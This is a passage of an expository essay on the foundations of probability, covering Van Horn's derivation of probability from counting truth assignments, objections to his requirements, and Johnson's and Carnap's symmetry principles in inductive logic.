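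Laplace's two throws show how much the probabilities can depend on this choice. With separate letters for heads and tails on each throw, the swaps give each of the four cases a probability of 1/4, as before. With only h₁ and h₂, for heads on the first and second throws, the one remaining swap exchanges the throws. It turns "heads, then tails" into "tails, then heads" and vice versa, and leaves the other two cases unchanged. Renaming invariance then permits a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed case. The probability of at least one head would be 2/3, which is d'Alembert's figure. Both vocabularies can describe every outcome, and renaming invariance gives no rule for choosing between them.

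### Why the premise must contain everything

Let a be "the patient has a cold" and b be "the patient has plague". Given only a ∨ b, invariance under renaming makes the two equally plausible. No doctor would accept this, because a doctor's premise is much longer and includes information about how common the two diseases are. Swapping a and b in that premise produces one that is not equivalent to the original, so the equality no longer follows.

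The requirement rests on the condition that A | X depends only on the query A and the premise X. Van Horn compares the plausibility function to a computer program whose only input is these two formulas. The program cannot look up what b stands for, so any meaning that matters must appear in the premise as a formula.

For instance, let a be "the ball is red" and b be "the ball is scarlet", with the premise a ∨ b. This premise is symmetric in a and b, although any English speaker knows that every scarlet ball is red. Adding b → a includes this knowledge and makes the premise equivalent to a. So a is certain and b is not, as it should be.

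The same condition rules out the robot that preferred the blue envelope to the green one without evidence, because its answer for s depends on what s stands for, even though the formulas are identical. A robot could still satisfy the condition while favouring the letter s itself, whatever s stood for, but renaming invariance rules out that robot.

The condition is an assumption. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is the objectivity of plausibility assignments assumed in the Jaynes-Cox formulation* points out that theorems like Cox's assume that A | B is a function of A and B, and show only which rules the function must obey. Someone who follows Savage in letting two people with the same information hold different probabilities can reject the assumption. Each person's plausibilities could still be a function of A and B, but different people could use different functions.

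Van Horn thinks that much of the controversy over Cox's theorem comes from unstated differences about whether one plausibility function applies to all problem domains. He notes that Halpern's counterexample assumes a separate function for each domain. On that view, renaming the letters of a problem about dice to get a problem about envelopes would involve two different functions, which need not agree. Van Horn replies that deductive logic has one relation of logical consequence for all subjects, so its extension should have one plausibility function, defined on one infinite set of symbols.

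This argument is persuasive if plausible reasoning is an extension of formal logic. But one can accept that validity does not depend on subject matter and still hold that plausibility does. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took this position when he declined to write the meanings of his predicates into the premise.

### Information that is hard to write down

The condition is reasonable only if the premise can contain all the relevant information. In at least one passage, Jaynes treats background information as a collection of propositions, and he criticizes accounts of Aristotelian logic for not mentioning it. Others doubt that propositions can express all the relevant information.

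*The Inference Framework* (2022) endorses the philosopher Mark Colyvan's point that some statements of interest are not propositions. The paper applies this to incomplete statements, such as "x is red" when x is unspecified. This poses little problem for renaming, since an incomplete statement conveys nothing definite about the world until someone completes it. Colyvan also objects that Cox's theorem presupposes that every proposition is true or false, which some logics deny. Van Horn accepts this restriction and confines his own theorem to classical logic.

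David Chapman, in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his website Meaningness, objects that probability theory by itself cannot express relationships among several objects, as predicate logic can. With finitely many objects, an easy answer is to use a separate letter for each basic sentence. A commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* imagines ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white. Twenty letters suffice, with 2²⁰ or about a million truth assignments. Another commenter replies that this method handles small problems one at a time but never the general case. That seems right for infinitely many birds, since a single propositional formula cannot make a separate statement about each one. Renaming propositional symbols therefore does not by itself cover premises about infinitely many birds.

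Van Horn himself raises a harder doubt, which is that background information might include "soft" relationships, meaning mere propensities for propositions to go together. For instance, most people believe that red hair and freckles tend to occur together but know no strict rule that connects them. Van Horn does not try to settle whether one can always express such beliefs as propositions, and he derives his result on the assumption that one can.

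In his earlier guide to Cox's theorem, by contrast, Van Horn allowed the premise to be a "state of information" that need not be a formula. He could do this because he was not counting truth assignments there. A state of information can include soft relationships, but it is unclear what swapping s and t would mean in information that nobody has written in symbols. We would have to judge whether two states of knowledge were the same apart from their labels, which is the judgment the formal requirement was supposed to replace.

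The device Van Horn offers instead is to add symbols for unobserved details, which statisticians call latent variables. Suppose we want a premise that expresses a probability of 0.7 for heads on a bent coin. Let u₁ to u₁₀ stand for ten fine-grained states of the throw, exactly one of which is true, and let h stand for heads. Then add

h ↔ (u₁ ∨ … ∨ u₇).

If the ten states are equally probable, heads has probability 0.7. Van Horn builds a larger, similar premise for a coin whose bias is unknown, with one set of letters for the possible biases and another for the fine-grained states of each throw. With enough letters, this premise approximates a continuous range of biases as closely as one likes.

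It is less clear that such formulas express what anyone knows. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 70 per cent of the time knows nothing about ten states. In another context, Jaynes mocked forced decompositions by noting that one can always split "the roof will leak" into cases according to the number of penguins in Antarctica, but that this does not help anyone reason about the roof. The ten states are more relevant than the penguins because they encode the figure of 0.7. But they show only that a formula can reproduce the right probability, and a person's actual evidence may have had a different form.

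Renaming invariance also does not give the 0.7. The formula that links h to the first seven states treats them differently from the last three, so the ten fall into two classes, just as the balls in the urn did once the premise included their colours. In the system with p = 0.2, each of the seven states in which h is true has an extra factor of 0.2, and each of the other three has a factor of 0.8. The probability of heads is then 1.4/3.8, or about 0.37. To get 0.7, we must also assume that defining h in terms of the ten states does not change their probabilities.

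## From defining new symbols to counting truth assignments

Van Horn generalizes the assumption used for the bent coin, requiring that introducing a new letter as an abbreviation not change the plausibility of anything that doesn't mention that letter. This requirement and three others replace all eleven of Clayton and Waddington's assumptions and lead to a much stronger result. Renaming invariance allowed the probability of a, given a ∨ b, to be anything from 1/2 to 1. The four requirements fix it at 2/3 and also determine every other probability on a finite premise.

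### Four requirements

Each requirement carries over to plausibility something that already holds in deductive logic.

R1 concerns logical equivalence. Suppose that X and Y are equivalent premises, and that the queries A and B agree on every truth assignment that satisfies X. Then

A | X = B | Y.

Given the die formula, for example, "the number is odd" is exactly as plausible as "the number is not even".

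R2 concerns definitions. Let s be a letter that occurs in none of A, X and E. Then

A | X = A | (s ↔ E) ∧ X.

Mathematicians introduce abbreviations of this kind in the middle of proofs. Adding e ↔ (s₂ ∨ s₄ ∨ s₆) to the die formula lets us write e for "the number is even". The formula's original consequences still follow, and every new consequence mentions e, so the plausibility of a 2 should not change.

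R3 concerns irrelevant information. Let Y be a formula that some truth assignment satisfies and that has no letter in common with A or X. Then

A | X = A | Y ∧ X.

A weather report in letters of its own makes no difference to the plausibility of a 2.

R4 concerns the partial ranking that deductive logic already provides. If A → B follows from X and B → A does not, then

A | X < B | X.

So "a 1" must be strictly less plausible than "a 1 or a 2".

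Van Horn keeps the assumptions that A | X depends only on the two formulas and that the same function applies to every subject. He does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two can be compared. He also does not need Cox's assumption that the plausibility of ¬A depends only on that of A, or the condition that plausibilities lie densely along a scale.

### Renaming and negation

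Clayton and Waddington had to assume renaming invariance, but it follows from R1 and R2. Let A(s) and X(s) be formulas in which s may occur, and let t be a letter that occurs in neither. Write A(t) and X(t) for the same formulas with t in place of s. Then

A(s) | X(s) = A(s) | (t ↔ s) ∧ X(s)

= A(t) | (t ↔ s) ∧ X(t)

= A(t) | (s ↔ t) ∧ X(t)

= A(t) | X(t).

In the first line, R2 introduces t as an abbreviation for s. The premise now makes s and t equivalent, so R1 lets us write t for s everywhere outside the definition, and then read the definition as defining s in terms of t. Now s occurs only in its own definition, so R2 lets us drop it. To swap two letters that are both in use, we rename them to two new letters, then rename those to the original letters in swapped order.

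The same steps work if we define t as ¬s. We write ¬t for s, read the definition as s ↔ ¬t, drop s, and finally rename t to s. The result is

A(s) | X(s) = A(¬s) | X(¬s).

Replacing a letter by its negation throughout the query and the premise therefore leaves the plausibility unchanged.

Renaming alone could not give heads a probability of 1/2 when tails was written as ¬h. Substituting ¬h for h now does, because it turns the premise h ∨ ¬h into an equivalent one, so h and ¬h are equally plausible. The probabilities for Laplace's two throws no longer depend on the vocabulary either. If h₁ and h₂ stand for heads on the first and second throws, negating one or both letters can turn any of the four cases into any other. Each case therefore has probability 1/4, which rules out d'Alembert's figure of 2/3 for at least one head.

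### Where R2 goes beyond renaming

Allowing negation as well as swapping does not make the three truth assignments that satisfy a ∨ b interchangeable. The four assignments for a and b can be drawn as the corners of a square, with "both" opposite "neither". Swapping or negating letters rotates or reflects the square, so opposite corners stay opposite. The premise a ∨ b excludes only "neither", so any such move that preserves the premise must leave "neither" in place. It therefore leaves "both" in place too and cannot exchange it with "a alone".

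A single definition makes the exchange possible. Let a be "the kitchen smoke alarm works" and b "the hall smoke alarm works", and define c as "exactly one of them works":

c ↔ (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b).

By R2, the definition does not change the plausibility of a. The premise a ∨ b allows three cases:

| Case | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | true | true | false |
| Only the kitchen alarm works | true | false | true |
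| Only the hall alarm works | false | true | true |

Each row has exactly two true letters. In fact, the premise and the definition together are equivalent to "exactly two of a, b and c are true", which treats the three letters alike. By renaming invariance, each letter is as likely as the others to be the false one. So each is false with probability 1/3, and

P(a | a ∨ b) = 2/3.

Both alarms work with probability 1/3, because that is the case in which c is false.

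The argument goes beyond renaming when it swaps b with c. We started with b as a basic statement and c as shorthand for a compound one, but the resulting formula doesn't show which was which. We could just as well define b as "exactly one of a and c". Swapping b and c exchanges "both" with "a alone" and leaves "b alone" unchanged, which no relabelling of a and b can do.

Van Horn calls the general operation a change of variables. Suppose a guidebook gives a restaurant one, two or three stars. We could use the letters s₁, s₂ and s₃ for "exactly one star", "exactly two" and "exactly three", or t₁, t₂ and t₃ for "at most one star", "at most two" and "at most three". We can define either set of letters in terms of the other. For example, s₂ is equivalent to t₂ ∧ ¬t₁, and t₂ is equivalent to s₁ ∨ s₂. The premise for the s-letters is that exactly one is true, while the premise for the t-letters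 is that t₁ → t₂, t₂ → t₃ and t₃ all hold. These premises look different, but each allows three truth assignments, and the assignments for one correspond one to one with those for the other. As there is no fundamental reason to prefer either vocabulary, the plausibility of a proposition should not depend on which we choose.

A change of variables between a query A with premise X and a query A′ with premise X′ is a one-to-one matching of the truth assignments that satisfy the two premises. It must also match the cases in which A holds with those in which A′ holds. If such a matching exists, invariance under change of variables requires that

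A | X = A′ | X′.

The matching need not depend on the subject matter. The kitchen alarm works in two of the three cases above, and two of the three ratings are "at most two stars". So "the kitchen alarm works", given that at least one alarm does, must be exactly as plausible as "at most two stars", given a rating from one to three.

R1 and R2 together imply this invariance. Conversely, R2 is a special case of it, because a definition matches each truth assignment with the one that also gives the new letter its defined value. Given R1, R2 and the invariance are therefore equivalent. Van Horn assumes R2 because it is easier to explain and justify.

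His proof gives every case a letter of its own. For a ∨ b, we define

t₁ ↔ a ∧ b

t₂ ↔ a ∧ ¬b

t₃ ↔ ¬a ∧ b.

The query a is now equivalent to t₁ ∨ t₂. The premise is equivalent to the statement that exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true, together with a ↔ (t₁ ∨ t₂) and b ↔ (t₁ ∨ t₃). The last two formulas have the form of definitions of a and b, which no longer occur anywhere else, so we can drop both formulas by R2. This leaves the plausibility of "one of the first two" in a 3-urn.

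The same steps work for any query A and any satisfiable premise X. If n truth assignments satisfy X, and m of these also satisfy A, then A | X equals the plausibility of "one of the first m" in an n-urn, so it depends only on m and n.

### From counts to ratios

R1 and R2 imply that doubling both counts leaves the plausibility unchanged. We may include an unused letter when we list the truth assignments, and since it can be true or false, both counts double, so one case out of three is as plausible as two out of six. For other multiples, such as three out of nine, we need R3. If we add the irrelevant premise that exactly one of three new letters is true, each old case becomes three, so one out of three becomes three out of nine, and by R3 the plausibility stays the same. With k new letters, the same argument multiplies both counts by k, so the plausibility depends only on the ratio m/n.

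The first three requirements permit a crude logic in which every proposition is certainly true, certainly false or undecided, and even one that gives all propositions the same plausibility. R4 excludes both. In an n-urn, "one of the first m" implies "one of the first m + 1" but not the reverse, so a larger ratio must have a strictly greater plausibility. No finite set of plausibility values is enough, because the premise s₁ → s₂, s₂ → s₃, …, sₙ₋₁ → sₙ makes each letter strictly more plausible than the one before, and n can be as large as we like.

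Van Horn's theorem follows. On a suitable scale, every plausibility function that satisfies R1 to R4 is given by

P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments satisfying A ∧ X) / (number satisfying X).

The scale matches plausibilities one to one with the rational numbers from 0 to 1 and keeps their order.

The sum and product rules, which Cox worked hard to derive, now follow by arithmetic. If A holds in m of n cases, ¬A holds in the other n − m, and the two fractions add up to 1. For the product rule, suppose that n truth assignments satisfy X, that B holds in k of them, and that A and B both hold in m. Then

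m/n = (k/n) × (m/k),

which is the probability of B times the probability of A given B.

The theorem would be worthless if no function could satisfy all four requirements. To show that one can, Van Horn defines A | X as the ratio of counts and checks each requirement:

- Equivalent formulas have the same satisfying truth assignments, so R1 holds.
- A definition extends each truth assignment in exactly one way, since E fixes the value of s. Neither count changes, so R2 holds.
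- An irrelevant premise Y multiplies both counts by the number of truth assignments that satisfy Y, so R3 holds.
- If A implies B but not the reverse, B holds in every case in which A does and in at least one more, so R4 holds.

The random-worlds method of *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* is an earlier use of the same ratio. It takes the worlds compatible with an agent's knowledge and sets the degree of belief in a statement to the fraction of them in which the statement is true. But it assumes from the start that the worlds are equally likely, based on the principle of indifference. In the new theorem, equal weights for the cases follow from requirements that do not mention weights.

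### Bertrand's boxes

The choice of premise still matters, as a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand shows. Three boxes stand in a row, each with two drawers that hold one coin apiece. One box holds two gold coins, another holds two silver coins, and the third holds one of each, but you do not know which box is which. You open the first drawer of the middle box and find a gold coin. What is the probability that its other drawer also holds gold?

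A tempting answer is 1/2. The middle box is either the one with two gold coins or the mixed one, and only one of these has gold in the second drawer. But the premise also includes information about the other two boxes, and six truth assignments satisfy it. In the table, each pair lists the first drawer and then the second:

| Left box | Middle box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| gold, gold | gold, silver | silver, silver |
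| silver, silver | gold, silver | gold, gold |
| gold, silver | gold, gold | silver, silver |
| silver, gold | gold, gold | silver, silver |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | gold, silver |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | silver, gold |

The second drawer of the middle box holds gold in four of the six cases, so the probability is 2/3. If the middle box is the mixed one, the gold coin in its first drawer fixes the position of both its coins, and the other two boxes can be in either order, which gives two cases. If the middle box holds two gold coins, the other two boxes can again be in either order, but one of them is the mixed box and its coins can lie either way round, which gives four cases.

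By the same theorem, 1/2 would have been correct for someone who knew only that each drawer of a single box holds a gold or a silver coin. Under R3 we cannot ignore the other boxes, even though they look irrelevant, because the statement that there is one box of each kind connects their letters with those of the middle box.

Van Horn uses the puzzle to suggest that Laplace's "equally possible" should mean that we have no further information that would split some cases into more parts than others. Suppose we also record which of the two gold coins lies in which drawer of the all-gold box, and do the same for the all-silver box. Each of the six cases then becomes four. The second drawer holds gold in 16 of the 24, so the probability is still 2/3.

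### Abbreviations and discoveries

R2 is compelling as a rule about abbreviations, because a doctor who starts to write "URI" for "upper respiratory infection" learns nothing about any patient by doing so. But a formula of the form s ↔ E can also express a discovery, and nothing in the plausibility function distinguishes the two uses.

In the system from the discussion of renaming, each letter is true with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose p is 0.2, a is "Anna carries the gene", s is "Sam carries the gene", and we learn that either both carry it or neither does. Beforehand, the probability was 0.04 that both carried it and 0.64 that neither did, so the probability that Anna carries it falls from 0.2 to 0.04/0.68, or 1/17. This drop is sensible if we have discovered something about two people, but absurd if someone has merely adopted s as another name for a. The premise is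 a ↔ s in both cases, so R2 requires the probability of a to stay unchanged in both, which happens only if p = 1/2.

Van Horn can reply that the probability of 0.2 for Sam must rest on some information, which belongs in the premise. Once the premise contains it, s is no longer a new letter, and R2 does not apply. If the premise contains nothing about s, then s has no content yet, and the first statement about it can be treated as a definition. This position is consistent, but it shows how much R2 depends on requiring the premise to contain all the information. For anyone who thinks a letter can have a probability before the premise mentions it, R2 amounts to an assumption that this probability is 1/2.

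Van Horn finds it artificial to try to avoid R2 by giving each problem a fixed, short list of letters, since deductive logic lets us extend any list by a definition. That seems right, but his main argument for R2, that definitions don't change which of the old statements follow from which, would also support conclusions we should reject.

Let s be a scientific theory and r a prediction that follows from it. Adding s → r to an empty premise also creates no new consequences about s alone. Yet recording this untested prediction lowers the probability of s from 1/2 to 1/3, because three truth assignments satisfy s → r and s is true in only one of them. R2 does not cover the addition, because s → r is not a definition, and R3 does not cover it, because s also occurs in the query.

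Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, examine what happens if all such additions must leave our conclusions unchanged. They study procedures that take in statements about probabilities and select some of the distributions that satisfy them. They call a procedure robust if its conclusions stay the same whenever we add information that places no constraint on the original vocabulary. Under mild assumptions, they prove that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment", meaning that if it concludes that a probability lies strictly between two bounds, the premises already imply that the probability lies between them or equals one of them. A robust procedure therefore cannot conclude from an empty premise that s has probability 1/2.

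So there must be some reason to require invariance under definitions but not under all harmless-looking additions. The natural reason is that a definition fixes the new letter's truth value in every case, while s → r leaves r open wherever s is false and so splits those cases in two. This explains why counting truth assignments is invariant under definitions but not under conditionals. The explanation will not persuade someone who doubts that the number of cases should matter.

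*The Principles of Probability* (2025) more cautiously presents the principle of indifference as an optional rule about exchanging symbols and leaves it out of the definition of inductive logic. Including it would prevent the system from covering all of modern probability theory, which does not require indifference. Van Horn accepts the stronger rule and recovers unequal probabilities through hidden variables, such as the ten states of the bent coin.

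### Equivalences that nobody has noticed

R1 assumes a reasoner who recognizes every logical equivalence, though it looks like the safest of the four requirements. Someone may know that the code to a safe is 298 + 587 without knowing that it is 885. Once the premise contains the rules of addition, the two statements about the code are equivalent, and R1 makes them equally plausible whether or not anyone has done the sum. Jaynes asked for equal plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge, which is arguably a weaker demand, because a person who has not done the sum does not know that the statements are equivalent.

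Betting is one way to argue that this person has made a mistake. Suppose they give each statement a probability of 0.5, treat the two as independent, and price bets accordingly. They sell one ticket for 50 cents, which pays a dollar if the code is not 298 + 587, and another for 25 cents, which pays a dollar if the code is both 298 + 587 and 885. Since 298 + 587 is 885, exactly one ticket must pay, so someone who buys both for 75 cents makes 25 cents whatever the code is.

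But a buyer with better factual information can make the same profit. Suppose the statements are "the shop is open" and "the lights are on", and the buyer knows that the owner never opens without switching on the lights. The seller again loses 25 cents for certain, yet nobody would call the seller illogical. The seller's information about the shop allows a case in which neither ticket pays, where the shop is open with the lights off, whereas arithmetic rules out any such case for the safe. The bets therefore reveal a fault only if we already expect the seller to know the sums.

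In propositional logic, a truth table can always show whether two formulas are equivalent. This may not help in practice, since a table for 300 letters has about 10⁹⁰ rows. So R1 is an idealization that ignores time and effort, much like the standard of validity in deductive logic.

The difficulty is worse in richer languages. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider languages that include arithmetic. They require only that every provable sentence have probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" be the sum of the probabilities of A and B if one can prove that A and B are not both true. No computable function meets these conditions. Some functions that meet them are computable "in the limit", meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right probability. But the program never indicates how close its current guess is, and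 Mercier and colleagues consider such a function useless to finite reasoners. An inductive logic for all of science would need a language that includes arithmetic, so R1 would then require something no machine could compute.

### Possible cases with probability zero

R4 implies that no case compatible with the premise has probability 0. A contradiction implies the full description of any such case, but not the reverse, so the case must be strictly more plausible than the contradiction, which is certainly false. A reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* found this assumption strong, and Van Horn's reply relies on the view that plausibilities describe our information, not the external world.

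For finite premises, the reply is convincing, and the objection concerns the wrong requirement. If we accept the sum rule, R1 and R2 are enough to give each of n cases the probability 1/n, which is greater than 0. Someone who wants to assign 0 to one of them would have to reject R2. The proof of the theorem does not assume the sum rule, so it needs R4, but only to compare queries about urns.

The demand for positive probabilities cannot be met with infinitely many premises. Suppose the theory s makes ten untested predictions, so the premise contains s → r₁ through s → r₁₀. If s is true, all ten predictions must be true, which is one case. If s is false, each prediction can be true or false, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The probability of s is therefore 1/1,025. It is positive for any finite number of predictions, but with infinitely many it would have to be smaller than every positive fraction,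 even though the premises don't refute s.

The forum post *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves that this is not limited to counting. It considers functions that assign a probability to every sentence given any consistent theory, including theories with infinitely many sentences. No such function can obey the laws of probability and assign probability 1 only to sentences that the theory proves. The proof takes an undecided sentence and adds to the theory infinitely many others that the function treats as evidence about it. Together they force the sentence's probability to 0 or 1, even though it remains undecided. A commenter replies that a good conditional probability need not handle arbitrary infinite theories, some of which no program could list.

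Van Horn avoids the problem by allowing only a single formula as a premise. He defends this restriction with the compactness theorem of propositional logic, by which anything that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. The theorem applies to deductive consequences, not to plausibilities. With ten predictions the theory has a probability of 1/1,025, and with eleven it has 1/2,049, so no finite selection of the premises yields the value for all of them.

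## Renaming individuals and properties, and learning from experience

Van Horn's theorem treats propositional symbols as letters without internal structure. If x₁ stands for "the first apple is red" and x₂ for "the second apple is red", the letters do not show that both sentences ascribe the same property. Inductive logic, which studies how strongly evidence supports conclusions it does not prove, makes this visible because its sentences are built from names of individuals and predicates for their properties. One can then permute the names and leave the predicates alone, or vice versa. Much of the subject concerns which permutations should leave probabilities unchanged before there is any evidence.

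The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced a "permutation postulate" for individuals in 1924. In *Pure Inductive Logic*, Paris and Vencovská regard his posthumous 1932 paper as the first important contribution to the modern subject. Carnap, who worked on inductive logic from 1942 until his death in 1970, arrived at the same postulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had read Johnson's passage on it and taken notes, but had forgotten doing so by the late 1940s.

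### Permuting apples, properties and atoms

Suppose a crate holds apples named a, b, c and so on, and we describe them with two predicates, Red and Sweet. Logicians call a complete description of one apple in these terms an atom. There are four atoms: red and sweet, red but not sweet, sweet but not red, and neither. A state description assigns an atom to every apple, so it corresponds to a truth assignment for the basic sentences Red(a), Sweet(a), Red(b) and so on.

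Clayton and Waddington's requirement allows any permutation of these basic sentences. For example, swapping Sweet(a) with Red(b) turns "a is red and sweet, and b is neither" into "a and b are both red but not sweet", so the two would have to be equally probable. Inductive logicians are more selective, because they permute whole names and whole predicates. Paris and Vencovská (2015), in *Unary Symmetry*, list four principles of this kind.

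Constant exchangeability allows any permutation of the apples' names ("constant" is the logician's word for a name). Carnap defended it with an example. Suppose the evidence is that a and b are red. Reasonable people may disagree about how probable this makes it that c is red, but each should assign the same probability to d being red. The evidence mentions neither c nor d, and deductive logic treats all individuals alike. For example, Red(c) implies Red(c) ∨ Red(a), just as Red(d) implies Red(d) ∨ Red(a). The principle therefore excludes any probability function that makes c more likely than d to be red on this evidence.

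Carnap did not require symmetry under renaming for every kind of name. If the names are numbers that give each apple's place in a row, a reasoner might expect neighbouring apples to resemble each other. He also required the symmetry only of initial probabilities, which come before any evidence. He agreed with de Finetti and Savage that a person's actual degrees of belief can lack this symmetry and still be rational.

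Under predicate exchangeability, swapping Red and Sweet throughout leaves probabilities unchanged, so an apple that is red but not sweet must be exactly as probable as one that is sweet but not red. Kließ and Paris (2013), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, note that the probability of an atom then depends only on how many negations it contains. "Both" and "neither" contain different numbers of negations, so a probability function can give 0.5 to "both", 0.1 to each of the mixed atoms and 0.3 to "neither". But it cannot make a crate that is uniform in colour and varied in taste more probable than one that is varied in colour and uniform in taste, since swapping the predicates turns one description into the other.

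A third principle, strong negation, allows one to replace a predicate by its negation throughout without changing any probability. An apple must then be red with probability 1/2, which excludes the function just described, where that probability is 0.6. Each of the four atoms must have probability 1/4, because negating one or both predicates can turn any atom into any other. Strong negation permits the crate that is uniform in colour and varied in taste, so it neither implies predicate exchangeability nor follows from it.

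Atom exchangeability allows all 24 permutations of the four atoms, whereas swapping and negating predicates yields only eight. Since those eight are among the 24, atom exchangeability implies both of the previous principles. It adds nothing to strong negation until there is a second apple.

Suppose that apple a is red and sweet. Someone who thinks that colour and taste have nothing to do with each other, and that each carries over to the next apple with probability 2/3, will give the following probabilities for b:

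| Apple b | Colour and taste separate | Permitted by atom exchangeability |
|---|---|---|
| Red and sweet | 4/9 | 2/5 |
| Red, not sweet | 2/9 | 1/5 |
| Sweet, not red | 2/9 | 1/5 |
| Neither | 1/9 | 1/5 |

The middle column satisfies the first three principles. Atom exchangeability rules it out, because some permutation of the atoms keeps "red and sweet" fixed and swaps "red, not sweet" with "neither". An apple that resembles a in one respect can therefore be no more probable than one that resembles it in none, which is a serious drawback of requiring this symmetry. Carnap's last system, published in 1980, measures how similar attributes such as colours are, so that evidence for one attribute can support a similar one more than a dissimilar one.

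Johnson and Carnap nevertheless accepted atom exchangeability. Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008) explain in *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic* that they did so because it follows from a postulate of Johnson's that both favoured. Under this postulate, the probability that the next apple has a given atom depends only on how many apples one has examined and how many of them had that atom.

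*Representation Theorems for Strong Predicate Exchangeability in Pure Inductive Logic* (Kließ, 2015) studies a principle that lies between these principles in strength. Suppose there is a third predicate, Large, and one apple is red and sweet but not large. It could be paired with an apple that is only large or with one that is only red. Kließ's principle makes the two pairs equally probable, because in each pair one apple has two of the properties and the other has one. Predicate exchangeability does not require this, because the apples share a property only in the second pair, and swapping predicates cannot change that. Kließ concedes that there may be no compelling independent argument for the principle, though it follows from a weakened form of Johnson's postulate.

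### Adding a property

These principles all concern a fixed list of predicates. Landes and colleagues would go further, because nobody has reason to think that the list contains every predicate. Language invariance therefore requires a family of probability functions, one for each finite list of predicates. The function for a longer list must agree with the function for a shorter one on every sentence the shorter list can express. In the version that Kließ and Paris study, every function in the family must also satisfy constant and predicate exchangeability. They point out that without predicate exchangeability the requirement would be trivial for functions that treat the apples as independent, because one could extend any such function arbitrarily.

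Language invariance excludes some probability functions that predicate exchangeability allows. Suppose a function assigns probability 1, before any evidence, to the claim that every apple is either red or sweet but not both. Swapping Red and Sweet leaves this claim unchanged, so predicate exchangeability allows it. Now suppose the language also contains Large. If the extended function treats all three predicates alike, it must also assign probability 1 to the same claim about Sweet and Large, and about Red and Large. No apple can meet all three conditions, since two of any three truth values must agree. The function therefore has no extension that satisfies predicate exchangeability.

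Adding more predicates lowers the limit. With three predicates, "exactly one of Red and Sweet" has a probability of at most 2/3. For functions that treat the apples as independent, the maximum falls to 1/2, by a formula that Kließ and Paris prove for language-invariant families.

### A symmetry that is too strong

Paris and Vencovská's *Symmetry's End?* (2011) examines the obvious candidate for a single principle underlying the exchangeability principles. This principle requires probabilities to stay the same under every one-to-one rearrangement of the sentences that preserves their logical relations. It implies constant, predicate and atom exchangeability, but only one function satisfies it. That function, which Carnap called c₀, gives probability 1 to all individuals having the same atom. After one red, sweet apple, c₀ gives probability 1 to every other apple being red and sweet.

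An example with an endless row of apples and the single predicate Red shows how this happens. We can match the possible rows with one another by changing how each begins. If a row begins with two red apples, we remove one of them. If it begins with a red apple and then one that is not red, we swap the two. If it begins with an apple that is not red, we put another such apple in front. This matching is one-to-one and preserves the logical relations between sentences. It pairs the rows in which the first two apples are red with the rows in which the first apple is red. So "the first two are red" must be as probable as "the first is red", and the probability that the first is red and the second is not must be zero.

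In a language with one predicate, no function satisfies the requirement once the reasoner knows that two particular individuals have the property. Paris and Vencovská conclude in *Symmetry's End?* that symmetry by itself is "too generous a notion" on which to found rational probabilities. The exchangeability principles may still be right, but the general appeal of symmetry does not support them. Each needs its own argument, such as the one Carnap gave for individuals.

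### Carnap's objection to equal weights

The function Carnap called c† gives every state description the same weight. Under c†, observing any number of apples doesn't change the probabilities for the rest, whereas under c₀ a single apple settles them. The counting theorem also yields c† when the premise contains no information about the apples.

Suppose there are four apples and one predicate, Red. c† gives each of the 16 state descriptions a probability of 1/16. If the first three apples turn out red, two state descriptions remain, one in which the fourth is red and one in which it is not, so the probability that it is red is still 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand red apples. Carnap objected that to adopt c† would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

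He proposed a different function, c*, in the appendix to his *Logical Foundations of Probability* of 1950. It first groups together the state descriptions that differ only in which apple is which. Carnap called such a group a structure description, and with one predicate it amounts to a statement of how many apples are red. c* gives every structure description the same weight and divides that weight equally among its members:

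| Red apples | State descriptions | Weight of each under c† | Weight of each under c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three apples are red, the fourth is now red with probability

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

Under c*, the probability that k apples are all red is 1/(k + 1), and the probability that k + 1 apples are all red is 1/(k + 2). If the first k apples are red, the probability that the next one is red is the second number divided by the first, (k + 1)/(k + 2). This probability is 1/2 before any apples are observed and 11/12 after ten red ones.

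Both c† and c* satisfy all four symmetry principles, so the principles give no reason to prefer either. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, if there are infinitely many apples, every function that satisfies constant exchangeability behaves as though the crate had an unknown proportion θ of red apples, with some probability distribution over θ, and each apple were red with probability θ independently of the others. Under c†, θ is certainly 1/2. Under c*, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Under c₀, θ is either 0 or 1.

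The probability that the first apple is red is then the average of θ, and the probability that the first two are red is the average of θ². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so finding one red apple never makes the next less likely to be red, and makes it more likely only if θ is uncertain. Exchangeability thus prevents a reasoner from learning in the wrong direction but does not require any learning. This guarantee requires an unlimited supply of apples. If there are only two apples, a and b, and exactly one is red, finding that a is red makes it certain that b is not.

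In 1952 Carnap extended c* to a whole continuum of functions, which a number λ indexes. With one predicate, if k of the n apples examined so far are red, the next is red with probability

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

The larger λ is, the more slowly the probability moves from 1/2 towards the observed proportion. Setting λ = 2 gives c*, setting λ = 0 gives c₀ once there is any evidence, and c† is the limit as λ grows without bound. Carnap compared choosing among these functions to choosing a saw or a car, which we replace if it proves unsatisfactory, though he later looked for more principled grounds. He also admitted that for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some possible worlds. His objection to c† is therefore that it prevents us from learning even in a world where nearly all apples are red, rather than that it must do badly.

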